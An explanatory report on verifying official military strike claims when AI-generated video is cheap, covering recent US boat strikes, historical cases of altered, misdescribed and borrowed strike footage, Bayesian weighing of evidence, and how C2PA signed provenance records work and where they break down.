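# Verifying government claims about military strikes when synthetic video is cheap

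## What a strike claim asserts and what cheap synthetic video changes

Governments announce air, missile and drone strikes in short written statements, often with a few seconds of video from the aircraft, drone or weapon involved. A strike claim is an official statement that a named force hit a named target at some place and time, with a stated result, and strike footage is the attached video. Journalists, foreign governments and open-source investigators (people who work from material anyone can obtain, such as posted videos, satellite images and public records) try to check these claims. Footage used to give them a reasonable starting point, because a convincing fake took skill and money. Realistic synthetic video, which an AI model has generated or substantially altered, now costs about a dollar a clip.

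A typical claim is U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, June 21, 2026* (2026), a press release from the headquarters that runs American military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. It has fewer than a hundred words, and they contain at least five separate assertions:

- A strike happened.
- It happened on 21 June, somewhere in the Caribbean.
- Joint Task Force Southern Spear carried it out.
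- The target was a vessel that "Designated Terrorist Organizations" operated and that was trafficking drugs.
- Two men died, six survived, and no American forces came to harm.

The command also posted a black-and-white clip. *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Toropin, 2026) describes it as showing a boat speeding through the water, a projectile and then flames. The clip is decent evidence for the first assertion but almost none for the fourth, since the military gave no evidence that the boat carried drugs. The location had to be inferred from another source. Airwars (2026), a non-profit that records civilian harm from military action, collected a US Coast Guard post announcing that Venezuela's rescue centre had taken over the search, and the naval news site USNI News inferred from that post that the strike was off the Venezuelan coast. Airwars found no report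 that anyone had recovered the six survivors, and it presumes them dead. The command's count of six survivors may well have been accurate when it was written, but it is a poor guide to how many people the strike killed.

The June strike belongs to a campaign that began on 2 September 2025, when US forces killed 11 people on a boat that President Trump said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Two of the 11 survived the first strike and died in a follow-up strike as they clung to the wreckage. Deaths were most frequent in the early months. *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026), from the campaign group StoptheDrugWar.org, gives 45 deaths in October 2025, 123 by the end of that year and none in July 2026. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the military had followed its own targeting procedure, but not of whether the strikes were legal.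 Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) cites a UPI count in which a strike on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the military had disclosed. Another on 5 December killed two more people and brought the toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The Washington Office on Latin America, a research and advocacy group, counted slightly more, with 249 killed or presumed dead by the end of November, including 23 survivors who were never recovered.

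### Five questions to ask of the footage

1. **Origin.** Who made the footage, and does it come from the source that people name?
2. **Integrity.** Has anyone altered it since the camera recorded it?
3. **Place and time.** Where and when did the camera record it?
4. **Completeness.** What happened before the clip starts, after it ends and outside the frame, and what other recordings exist?
5. **Support.** Supposing all of that checks out, does the footage bear out the claim?

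Footage is authentic if it comes from the stated source and nobody has altered it. Signed provenance records (tamper-evident histories attached to a media file) can show at most that footage is authentic, and authentic footage can still have a false caption.

Confirming a video's origin doesn't establish its integrity. In the first days of the 2026 Iran war, the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second address to Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* recounts how the verification team at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the picture was real but the voice was AI-generated.

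A boat strike on 6 November 2025 shows that a video's origin can be much easier to establish than the rest of a strike claim. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, posted a black-and-white clip on X and wrote that American forces had hit a vessel "trafficking narcotics" in international waters and killed three men. The clip's origin was clear because it was on Hegseth's own account. Checking the rest took weeks and depended partly on currents carrying wreckage ashore. According to Airwars, a resident of Colombia's Guajira Peninsula heard a boom and filmed a plume of smoke over the Gulf of Venezuela late that afternoon. Two days later, a scorched 30-foot boat lay on the same shore, with two bodies, life jackets, charred jerrycans and dozens of packets that seemed to contain marijuana. A *New York Times* analyst matched the wreck to Hegseth's clip by the shape of the hull and the pattern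 of damage.

That is good evidence that the clip records a real strike on about the right day. But Airwars could not determine the location for lack of satellite imagery, and without a location nobody can check the claim that the boat was in "international waters". A local man reported a third body on the Venezuelan side, which would fit the stated toll. The packets give the trafficking charge more support than it has in most of these cases, but they do not show which organisation, if any, ran the boat. Colombia's president first thought the dead were Dominican and later suggested that they were Colombian or Venezuelan. When the *Times* published its investigation at the end of December, forensic staff had not yet performed an autopsy.

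### What strike footage usually is

Most strike footage comes from a camera built for finding and tracking targets. Some of these cameras work in daylight, but many are infrared. Infrared cameras register heat and display it as shades of grey, and the operator can choose whether hot things appear white or black. This is why Associated Press' *US military strike on alleged drug boat in the eastern Pacific* (2026) describes "a black, boat-shaped image" and then an apparent explosion. The footage usually has no sound.

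Text and symbols around the picture on the operator's screen typically show the time, the aircraft's position, the coordinates of the spot under the crosshairs and the distance to it. Military video systems commonly store the same data in a separate track alongside the picture. Investigators would want this data, but militaries tend to remove it before release because it could reveal where their aircraft fly and how well their sensors work. Militaries also crop and shorten the clip, and the social media platform compresses it again.

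The clip of the 30 November strike is typical. It is ten seconds long, black and white, and partly blurred. AFP's *US military says six killed in Caribbean boat strike* (2026) quotes Southern Command's description of the target as a "go-fast vessel operating along established narco-trafficking routes". But according to Inquisitr, AFP and UPI both noted that the boat seems to be floating motionless before it explodes. The clip starts too late to show whether the boat had broken down, its crew had stopped on seeing an aircraft, or an earlier shot had disabled the engine.

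Public strike footage is poor partly because of choices made at release, as the sensors can record much better video. Members of Congress saw a far clearer and more zoomed-in recording of the 2 September 2025 strike than the grainy public version, according to officials quoted in a news report that Airwars archived. The recording was also much longer. A source in Cyprus Mail's *Pentagon faces legal questions after video shows second strike* (2025) said that the camera followed the two survivors for about an hour while they tried to right the boat.

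The footage's low quality also makes fakes harder to spot. PolitiFact (2026), an American fact-checking organisation, advises readers to look for garbled shop signs, inconsistent lighting, unnatural textures and odd background sound. A silent video of a grey smudge on open water gives them very little of this to inspect.

### What a synthetic clip costs in late 2026

Google's video model Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November 2026, generates 15 seconds of video at a time and costs 30% less than the previous version, according to the company's announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026). TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) lists prices from Google's own pages of about 7 cents a second at 720p, 2.3 cents at 360p and 21 cents at 4K. A fake as long as the 30 November clip would therefore cost about 70 cents at 720p, or 23 cents at 360p, which is closer to the resolution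 needed for a grainy sensor feed. The user can then revise the clip with typed instructions and extend it to 30 seconds.

In October the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (roughly, "Prices fall from yuan to cents") that Vidu Q4, a cheaper rival to Google's model, started at 0.09 yuan a second, a little over one US cent. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that standard clips run 15 to 30 seconds and routinely include sound. It also ranks a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run privately, among the three best. A developer who sells access through its own servers can refuse requests or watermark the output, but it cannot enforce either on a copy that someone else runs. The rankings come from viewers choosing between ordinary clips without knowing which model made them, so they are only indirect evidence of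 how well a model imitates an infrared feed. But a strike clip is short, silent and monochrome, which makes it one of the easier clips to generate.

Rules of thumb for spotting synthetic video go out of date quickly. In March 2026 PolitiFact suggested being suspicious of clips about eight seconds long, because some generators, including Google's Veo, stopped there. By November that clue had lost most of its value. Length is still useful for judging much longer recordings, because a continuous hour, like the unreleased recording of the first boat strike, far exceeds the 30 seconds that these products offer.

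### The Iran war as a test of scale

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. Iran fired back at Israel, American sites and Gulf states, and Israel also attacked Lebanon. In mid-June Washington and Tehran reached an interim deal to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026). The two sides were soon trading attacks again, then agreed to stop and resume talks, according to an official cited in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. By 8 July they had exchanged new strikes and Trump was suggesting that negotiations might be "over", according to ABC News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026). They were negotiating quietly in early November, Salem (2026) reported for CNN in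 *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*.

Fakes began circulating as soon as the first missiles were fired. On 4 March, five days into the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, wrote that it "might have already broken the record" for AI-generated videos and images going viral during a conflict. Sardarizadeh was debunking such material daily, so the judgement deserves some weight, but it is still an impression. Sardarizadeh gave no total, and no fact-checking organisation seems to have published a count of the war's fakes since.

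*State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Journal, describes a widely shared clip of crowds staring up at a burning high-rise, supposedly in Bahrain after an Iranian attack. The clip was synthetic, and accounts associated with the Iranian government had spread it. Two cars in it seemed fused together, and a man's elbow passed through a backpack. Iran's internet shutdown also cut off ordinary people whose phone videos might have contradicted such clips.

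Much of the false material was made without AI. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst in Israel, told PolitiFact that people were passing off footage of Iranian missile strikes from 2024 and 2025 as new. Others reused footage of a 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China. Such recordings are real, but the dates or locations claimed for them are false. Users also wrongly called a photojournalist's picture of crowds in Tehran AI-generated. This kind of confusion adds to what scholars call the liar's dividend, the benefit a person or state gains by dismissing real evidence as fake.

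### How far a clip should move a viewer

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Suppose an anonymous account posts a clip of a burning fuel depot and names the air force that bombed it. Before seeing the clip, an analyst gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers here are invented.) There is a 60% chance that a clip like this would appear if the strike happened, but only a 5% chance if it didn't, because faking one takes effort. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5 = 12, so the odds rise to 3 to 1 and the analyst should be 75% confident. If fakes become so cheap that the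 chance of such a clip appearing without a strike rises to 30%, the same clip has a likelihood ratio of only 2, so the odds rise to just 1 to 2 and the analyst should be 33% confident.

Clips from official accounts probably lose less of their value as evidence than other clips do. A defence ministry could always afford a good fake, but the risk of exposure deterred it, and cheaper software does little to reduce that risk.

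The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. A boat explodes in much the same way whether it carries cocaine or fish, so a typical boat-strike clip has a ratio close to 1 for the trafficking charge. Even an authentic clip therefore barely changes the odds that the boat was trafficking drugs.

The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent of each other given whether the claim is true. A thousand reposts of one clip count as one piece of evidence. A burnt hull that drifts ashore and is found by people with no connection to the Pentagon counts separately, which is why the claim about the November 2025 boat is better supported than the claim about the June 2026 boat.

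## How official strike footage has misled without AI, and with it

Governments were misleading people with strike footage long before AI could generate any. The cases fall into four kinds:

- Altered footage records the strike in question, but a person or a piece of software has changed the recording in a way that affects what a viewer would conclude.
- Misdescribed footage records a real strike without any such change, but the attached claim is wrong about the place, the target or the force responsible.
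- Borrowed footage shows something else, such as an older war or a video game, and a government presents it as the event it is talking about.
- Synthetic footage is video that an AI model generated or substantially altered.

None of these definitions requires an intent to deceive. Officials sometimes believe their own captions, and outsiders can rarely tell.

### A train at three times its real speed

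On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia while a passenger train was crossing it. The first bomb cut a carriage in half. The crew then aimed at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The next day General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, showed reporters the video, in which the train seems to appear suddenly, and said that the pilot had noticed the train "with less than a second to go".

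But the video was running at nearly three times its real speed, as the German newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported in January 2000, nine months after the press conference. The World Socialist Web Site (2000) quotes the calculation. The train is in view for 2.3 seconds before the bomb hits, so it would have to be travelling at 300 kilometres an hour to cover the distance. Serbian trains were slow, but even at 100 kilometres an hour, this one would have needed 3 × 2.3 = 6.9 seconds. This test of the footage's integrity requires only a stopwatch and a rough idea of how much track is visible.

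CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* reports that, according to a spokesman at NATO's military headquarters, NATO had already found the fault in October 1999 and attributed it to an error in the intelligence analysts' software. The US Air Force saw "no reason" to announce it, and the fast version stayed on NATO's website. A Pentagon spokesman described the acceleration as a normal effect of converting gun-camera footage. NATO's own spokesman, Jamie Shea, gave Amnesty International a different explanation, which appears in its report *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*. He said analysts had so much tape to review each day that the tapes ran fast to save time. These explanations don't fit together very well. None of them implies that anyone set out to fool the press, but the three months of silence after October are harder to excuse.

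Correcting the speed weakened Clark's account but did not overturn it. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the video, argued that the weapons officer had deliberately targeted the train. A committee that reviewed the report for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reasoned that even on Wenz's figures the crew had less than seven or eight seconds to react. Although the footage was misleading about how much time the crew had, it was still useful evidence of where they were aiming. The committee noted that the crosshairs stay on the bridge throughout, and that the train comes into view only once the first bomb is in flight. It recommended against an investigation, though its members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless.

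### Real strikes with the wrong caption

In September 2015 the American-led coalition fighting Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that then held much of Iraq and Syria, bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul. The same day, it posted a silent black-and-white clip of the strike on YouTube, with a caption describing the target as a car-bomb factory. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), written for the *New York Times*, established that the houses belonged to Basim Razzo, who worked for a telecommunications company, and his brother. The strike killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. When Razzo found the video, he recognised the houses from the first few frames.

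The clip was authentic, and the caption had roughly the right place and date, but nothing in the footage supported the claim that the target was a factory. The video shows a direct hit on each house and nothing moving nearby, though some of Razzo's friends had assumed that an ISIS convoy was passing.

The coalition took 15 months to admit the mistake. Its staff had judged the report of civilian deaths credible by 30 October 2015, less than six weeks after the strike, but the coalition left the deaths out of its public count. A spokesman later called this "an administrative oversight". Razzo took a nine-page dossier to the US embassy in Baghdad and heard nothing useful. In November 2016 Khan and Gopal sent the coalition a link to the video, and a press officer replied that the log had no entry for that date. Soon afterwards the video disappeared from YouTube, and over the following weeks the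 coalition removed all its other strike videos. It confirmed the strike in December. In March 2017 an army lawyer offered Razzo $15,000, which he refused as an insult.

Khan and Gopal later obtained part of the internal inquiry. Intelligence had described the houses as an ISIS command centre, so the car-bomb caption did not match the coalition's own file. The source had apparently confused the houses with a former military building next door. A drone then filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. This footage was authentic, and the coalition had all of it, but was still misled. The drone recorded "no overtly nefarious activity", but the coalition judged footage of men opening a gate to be consistent with a headquarters.

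One family's case is little evidence of how common such mistakes were, so Khan and Gopal surveyed three areas of northern Iraq: the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, and the Aden district of eastern Mosul. They visited the sites of all 103 air strikes that hit these areas during ISIS rule. They interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, compared satellite images from before and after the strikes, and mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived. They then gave the coordinates to air force analysts at the coalition's base in Qatar, who checked them against the strike log.

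The log recorded a coalition strike within 50 metres of 30 of the sites. Six of those strikes had killed civilians, at least 21 in total. Within 600 metres, the log had matches for 65 sites, and 15 of those strikes had killed at least 54 civilians. Either way, roughly one strike in five killed a civilian. The coalition's own data listed 89 such strikes out of more than 14,000 in Iraq, or about one in 157, so the rate in the survey was 31 times as high.

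Six strikes is a small number, and the three areas are not a random sample of Iraq. But if the 30 strikes had been a random draw, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 8% to 39%, and even 8% is 12 times the official rate. Khan and Gopal also think their choice of areas was conservative, because it left out western Mosul and every strike after December 2016. Three weeks after they published, the coalition had not responded in public, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017).

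The survey also found strike videos that were more reliable than the military's records. According to the log, the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, and the nearest to its main bridge was 150 metres away. But the coalition had itself posted videos of direct hits on both.

Russia's defence ministry often misstated the location of a strike as well as its target. When Russia began bombing Syria on 30 September 2015, the ministry said that it was hitting only ISIS, and it posted videos of the strikes on YouTube. On 3 October it released a video that it said showed a strike on an ISIS "command center" near Raqqa. Syrian activists compared the footage with other images the same day and found that it showed Al-Latamneh, a town more than 200 kilometres away that other rebels held. Casagrande (2015) pointed out in *Russian Disinformation on Airstrikes in Syria* that Syria's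 state news agency published footage of the same strike and gave its location as a third town.

The investigative group Bellingcat then started checking every video the ministry posted. Volunteers matched roads, buildings and trees with satellite images and looked up who controlled the area. A day after the project began, they had located 12 of the first 14 videos, according to Bellingcat's *Initial Findings of the Crowdsourced Geolocation and Analysis* (2015). By 25 October they had checked 60 and failed to locate nine. Bellingcat's *What Russia's Own Videos and Maps Reveal About Who They Are Bombing* (2015) reported that only one of the 60 was confirmed to show a strike on ISIS at the place the ministry had named. Another 14 videos of supposed strikes on ISIS were filmed where the ministry said, but none of those places was known to be under ISIS control.

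Atlantic Council's *Distract Deceive Destroy* (2019) uses the same project's data to break down the first two weeks in more detail. The ministry published 43 videos, and volunteers located 36. The ministry had described 30 of the 36 as strikes on ISIS, but only one of those 30 hit an ISIS-held area. It gave both the right place and the right target in only six. Control of territory is an imperfect test, since ISIS members could have been hiding in another group's area, but that would hardly explain 29 of the 30 strikes. The test was also not biased against Russia, since it relied on the ministry's own map of who held what, which a Russian general had used at a briefing.

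The ministry changed the wording of its captions instead of publishing corrections. From 12 October it mostly called the targets "terrorists" or "militants", and many captions gave only the province. Of the next 34 videos, only two were labelled as strikes on ISIS (a graphic in the Atlantic Council's report gives four). Vague captions are harder to prove wrong. When the ministry returned to specific captions in November, it passed off a grain store as an oil depot 150 kilometres away.

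On 6 March 2026 the US and Ecuador released video of an explosion at what they said was a drug traffickers' camp in San Martín, an Ecuadorian village on the Colombian border. Ecuador said the camp could hold 50 people, according to Task & Purpose's *US, Ecuador strike suspected drug trafficking camp near Colombian border* (2026). Hegseth wrote that the US military was "now bombing Narco Terrorists on land".

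Reporters visited the village within days, and The New York Times published *The U.S. said it helped bomb a drug camp* before the end of the month. The landowner showed them his title to the land and photos of a cattle and dairy farm. Four farmworkers said in separate interviews that Ecuadorian soldiers had come on 3 March, beaten workers and set fire to the buildings. Villagers said helicopters returned three days later and bombed the smouldering remains while soldiers filmed. Four people with knowledge of the operation said American troops had no direct part in the bombing, although one official said the US had sent a helicopter to assist.

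The claim was therefore incomplete, because the clip starts three days after the fire, and it was also poorly supported. There is strong evidence that this was a working farm, but it is less clear whether a trafficker ever slept there. A retired head of Ecuadorian army intelligence said he had heard from senior officials that the leader of a Colombian armed group had, but he also confirmed that the US was not involved in the bombing. The armed group denied using the farm, though it would probably have done so either way. Ecuador said its soldiers had found guns but published no evidence of them, which is unusual for its military. The Pentagon repeated that the two countries had acted "jointly" and refused to give details. Ecuador's president did not answer the reporters' questions.

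### Old wars and video games

On 14 November 2017 the Russian defence ministry posted what it called "irrefutable evidence" that American forces in Syria were protecting ISIS. One image, supposedly of an ISIS convoy five days earlier, came from a promotional video for a phone game called AC-130 Gunship Simulator. The cropped image still included part of an on-screen notice that the game was in development. Bellingcat's *The Russian Ministry of Defence Publishes Screenshots of Computer Games as Evidence* (2017) shows that the other images came from videos filmed in Iraq in 2016, one of which the Iraqi defence ministry had published to show its own air force bombing ISIS.

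Russia's Defense Ministry explicitly offered the images as proof, although this was not a typical strike claim, since they were stills and the accusation was that the US had held its fire. Twitter users identified the game image by checking its origin, and the Iraqi ones by checking where and when they were taken, all on the same day. The ministry deleted the posts within hours, according to The Washington Times (2017), which quotes the Kremlin's response that "mistakes happen". Meduza's *Russia's Defense Ministry blames a civilian employee for tweeting a videogame screenshot* (2017) reports that the ministry stood by the accusation and posted new images to support it.

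It is less clear that Pakistan meant its game footage as evidence. During the fighting with India in May 2025, the government's X account posted a speech by the information minister over a montage of military clips. The first clip, from the military simulation game Arma 3, showed anti-aircraft fire bringing down a fighter jet. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pakistan X account posts video game footage*, the montage implied that the jet was Indian. Other users soon recognised the game. The government replied that it had used the clip "for reference" and that Pakistan really had shot down Indian Rafale jets, which the *Examiner* says the US confirmed.

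Such clips are easy to catch because the original is usually online. Full Fact's *Clip of fighter jet being shot down is from video game* traced an Arma 3 clip that people were sharing with the same claim to a longer, sharper version on YouTube, posted in March 2022 with the game named in the description. In 2023, according to the *Examiner*, Sudan's government posted Arma 3 footage as a record of its operations against a rival paramilitary force.

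The White House has used game footage openly. On 4 March 2026 it posted a minute-long video that opens with a scene from Call of Duty and cuts to footage of real strikes on Iran. Nothing in the video marks which parts are real, according to ABC News' *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage* (2026). The video drew more than 58 million views. Other posts combined strike footage with clips from Grand Theft Auto, superhero films and SpongeBob SquarePants.

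These videos were advertisements for the war, and few viewers can have mistaken the SpongeBob clips for strike footage, but the posts do blur the line between promotion and evidence. One 38-second clip, captioned with the operation's name, included older stock footage of American aircraft. Reuters identified the footage within a week, in a report carried as Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026). When reporters asked about the videos, a White House spokeswoman said that the White House would keep "showcasing" Iranian missiles "being destroyed in real time". She was describing a record of results, which is a reason to hold the real footage in the videos to the same standard as any other strike footage.

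### AI-generated footage

In the best-known case of a senior official posting a probably synthetic strike video, the strike itself was real. Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared six seconds of black-and-white footage that appeared to come from a security camera at the prison gates. The *New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used the footage, then deleted it and added notes to their coverage. DW, another German broadcaster, concluded that someone had most probably used AI to make the video from an old picture of the gate.

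Checking where the clip came from showed that it was fake. A text archived by Airwars shows that news reports were already questioning it while it was still spreading. There was little doubt about the strike itself, which Iran's judiciary confirmed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes a phone video of smoke over the prison, filmed from a nearby flat and sent to the human rights group WITNESS that day. A viewer who concluded from the fake that Israel had not bombed the prison would have been wrong.

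It is unclear whether Saar knew the clip was AI-generated. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1221* records that a network of more than 50 fake X accounts posted an AI-generated video of the attack during the strikes and urged Iranians to free the inmates. Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital threats, concludes in *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2026) that an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor most likely ran the network. The researchers reached this conclusion by weighing alternative explanations and have only medium confidence in it. Even if they are right, the foreign minister could have found the clip on social media. Saar does not seem to have issued a public correction.

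In 2026, accounts with ties to Iran's government, rather than a ministry itself, spread a synthetic clip of a burning tower in Bahrain. Visual errors exposed it as fake within about a week of the war's start. Iran really had hit buildings in Bahrain, so the clip exaggerated a real campaign. Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, told the Associated Press that state actors use such videos to support a statement they already want to make about the war.

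Iran's embassy in Austria, an official source, published an AI-generated picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag after the strike on a school in Minab. RTVE's fact-checkers traced the picture to Google's AI models with SynthID, a Google tool that looks for a hidden mark in those models' output, and EBU reported the result within days. The attack was real, and the fake was a still image of its aftermath. Iran does not seem to have publicly acknowledged either fake. There also does not seem to be a documented case of a defence ministry releasing an AI-generated clip as proof of a strike that never took place.

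### How often fabrication was the problem

This section covers eleven episodes, counting the Russian videos from Syria as one. Seven involved invented images, three made with AI and four taken from video games. But this count gives a White House meme the same weight as the captions of an entire air campaign. Counted by clip, most of the misleading footage showed real strikes, because the Russian ministry misdescribed 30 of them in its first two weeks in Syria alone. A government clearly presented video as a record of its own side's military operation in only six episodes: Grdelica, Mosul, Syria, Ecuador, Sudan and Saar's Evin clip. Of these, Sudan's footage was invented and Saar's probably was.

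Five of the eleven episodes date from 1999 to 2023, before realistic AI video was cheap. Three of the six since May 2025 involved synthetic video. These are far too few cases to estimate a rate, but they are a reason not to assume the older pattern will hold.

The cases are also a biased sample, because somebody had to catch each one and journalists had to find it worth reporting. That favours embarrassing mistakes with an original that anyone can look up. Twitter users identified a phone game in less than a day. Razzo waited 15 months, even though he had lived in Michigan, spoke English and had a relative at Yale who wrote about the strike in the *New York Times*. Khan and Gopal found families in Qaiyara whose children's deaths nobody had reported. Misdescribed strikes are therefore probably much more common than the list suggests. The same could be true of synthetic clips, since a fake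 good enough to escape notice would not be on the list either.

Bellingcat's audit is the only case that gives a proper error rate for captions, because it covers every video that one ministry posted over a fixed period. That rate applies only to that ministry in the autumn of 2015, and nobody seems to have repeated the audit since synthetic video became cheap.

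## How signed provenance records work and what they could prove about a strike

Content Credentials is the main open standard for signed provenance records, which are tamper-evident histories attached to media files. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. If defence ministries signed their strike footage, viewers could more easily check that a clip was authentic, but the signature would not prove that its caption was true.

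### What a record contains

Suppose a drone's camera supported the standard. C2PA (2026) sets out the format in version 2.3 of its technical specification, which version 2.4 has since followed. The steps would be roughly these:

1. The camera's software writes a series of statements called assertions. One might give the camera model, another the time and position.
2. The software runs the video through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The software stores this hash as another assertion, which ties the record to this exact file.
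3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but making it requires the secret one.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the owner of the key. The software that checks records, called a validator, has a trust list of authorities it accepts.
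6. It sends the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside organisation that countersigns it with the date and time.

If someone trims the video, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard therefore writes a new record with a new hash, lists the changes, and keeps the old record inside the new one as an "ingredient". With enough care, this gives a chain of records back to the camera.

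The main signature identifies a product, not a person or organisation. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, a publisher now adds its name in a separate statement, which it signs with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose. A defence ministry would need something similar. Otherwise, its signature might show only that the clip came from an approved editing program, which anyone can buy.

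The signer does not vouch for everything in the file. The specification attributes "created" assertions to the signer, but not "gathered" ones, such as a description that a person typed in. Ordinary GPS data, even if the hash covers it, counts as the signer's statement only if the signer copies it into a created assertion. A ministry could therefore publish a correctly signed clip that contains coordinates and later deny having vouched for them.

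The timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time, but not how long before then the footage was filmed. If a ministry signs a clip from 2019 today, the timestamp will show today's date. The timestamp also keeps the record valid after the certificate expires or the authority revokes it.

### Valid, broken and missing records

| What the validator finds | What a viewer can conclude | What remains unknown |
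|---|---|---|
| The file matches, the signature is good and the certificate is on the trust list ("trusted") | An approved product signed this exact file, by the date of any timestamp | Whether the scene was real, the caption accurate and the recording complete |
| The same, but the certificate is not on the list ("valid") | The holder of some key signed this exact file | Who the holder is, since a forger can make a certificate too |
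| The file or the record doesn't match the signature | Something changed after signing | Whether the change affects the meaning |
| No record | Almost nothing, at present | Everything |

A broken record is weaker evidence of deception than it sounds, because compressing a video in a messaging app breaks the match between the file and its signed record, just as painting out a person does. IPTC notes that the software can't distinguish a malicious change from an innocent one.

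How much a missing record matters depends on how often the supposed source signs its clips. If a ministry signs nothing, its real clips and the fakes that use its name all lack signatures, so a missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. In an invented example, a ministry signs everything and 95% of its real clips still have their records when they reach viewers. Only 5% of its real clips arrive unsigned, compared with practically all of the fakes, so a fake is about 20 times as likely as a real clip to arrive unsigned. If platforms removed half of the records, the ratio would fall to 2. One ministry could therefore make its own signature useful before others adopt the standard, but it would depend on platforms to preserve the records.

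### From the drone to a viewer's phone

The chain of signed records would currently fail at the first step, recording. IPTC's list of the main products that support the standard includes phones, cameras, AI generators, and editing and publishing software, but no aircraft sensors. Camcorders gained support only in 2025, starting with Sony's PXW-Z300, according to 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (a Japanese column on how to prove that footage is real).

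Military drones already record most of the facts a checker would want, in a data track alongside the picture. The American standard for this track, ST 0601, divides it into packets of numbers that include the aircraft's altitude and the direction the camera is pointing. A checker can use trigonometry to calculate the target's coordinates from these and the aircraft's position. If the aircraft is 5,000 metres above a flat sea and the camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, the horizontal distance to the target is 5,000 ÷ tan 30°, or about 8,660 metres. An error of one degree in the angle would change the result by about 360 metres, which would rarely change the conclusion about whether a boat was in international waters.

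Each packet ends with a checksum, a short number that catches transmission errors. It does not protect against a forger, who can change the coordinates and recompute it. Outsiders could rely on the data only if it were signed and they could see it.

Militaries remove the data before release partly because the same trigonometry can give the aircraft's position from the boat's. Under C2PA, when a program uses one file as the source for another, it can delete an assertion, such as the position, from the old record, but it must note which one it deleted. It isn't allowed to delete the list of edits or the hash of the video. The old claim still contains a hash of the deleted assertion, so the ministry could later show the coordinates to a judge, who could confirm that they are the ones the camera signed. To keep the position secret until then, the camera would have to mix random bytes into the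 assertion before hashing it, and the press office would have to delete those bytes too. Otherwise, an ordinary computer could find the position by hashing each of the Caribbean's roughly 275 million squares of 100 by 100 metres until one matched.

Few tools handle this kind of deletion well. For now, IPTC tells news publishers to use "clean slate stamping", which means stripping out the whole record and signing a new one at publication. This is sensible for a newspaper that needs to protect a source, but if a military press office did it, the public record would start at the press office and would no longer include the hash of the coordinates.

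Conversion and editing are also likely to break the chain. Adobe Premiere supports the standard, but the specialist programs that newsrooms use to cut video don't, according to 小寺. A program can also list only the changes it registers as edits, so the software error that NATO blamed for the speeded-up Grdelica video might never have been listed.

The last stage is the social platform. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" mark on images that have a valid record, and clicking it shows which tool made the image and who owns the certificate. But LinkedIn strips the record from the copy it displays, so the user has to trust what LinkedIn reports. Google uses the standard to mark some YouTube videos as made with a camera. X, where Hegseth posted the clip of the November 2025 boat strike, isn't on IPTC's list, though IPTC doesn't claim the list is complete. If someone films their screen or downloads a stripped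 copy and reposts it, the record is gone.

Publishers can sometimes recover a lost record by matching the video to a registry, using either a hidden watermark or a fingerprint (a summary of what the picture looks like). IPTC warns that both methods produce false matches and miss real ones. They may do worse on strike footage, because videos of grey boats on grey water look much alike.

### What a public strike page contains

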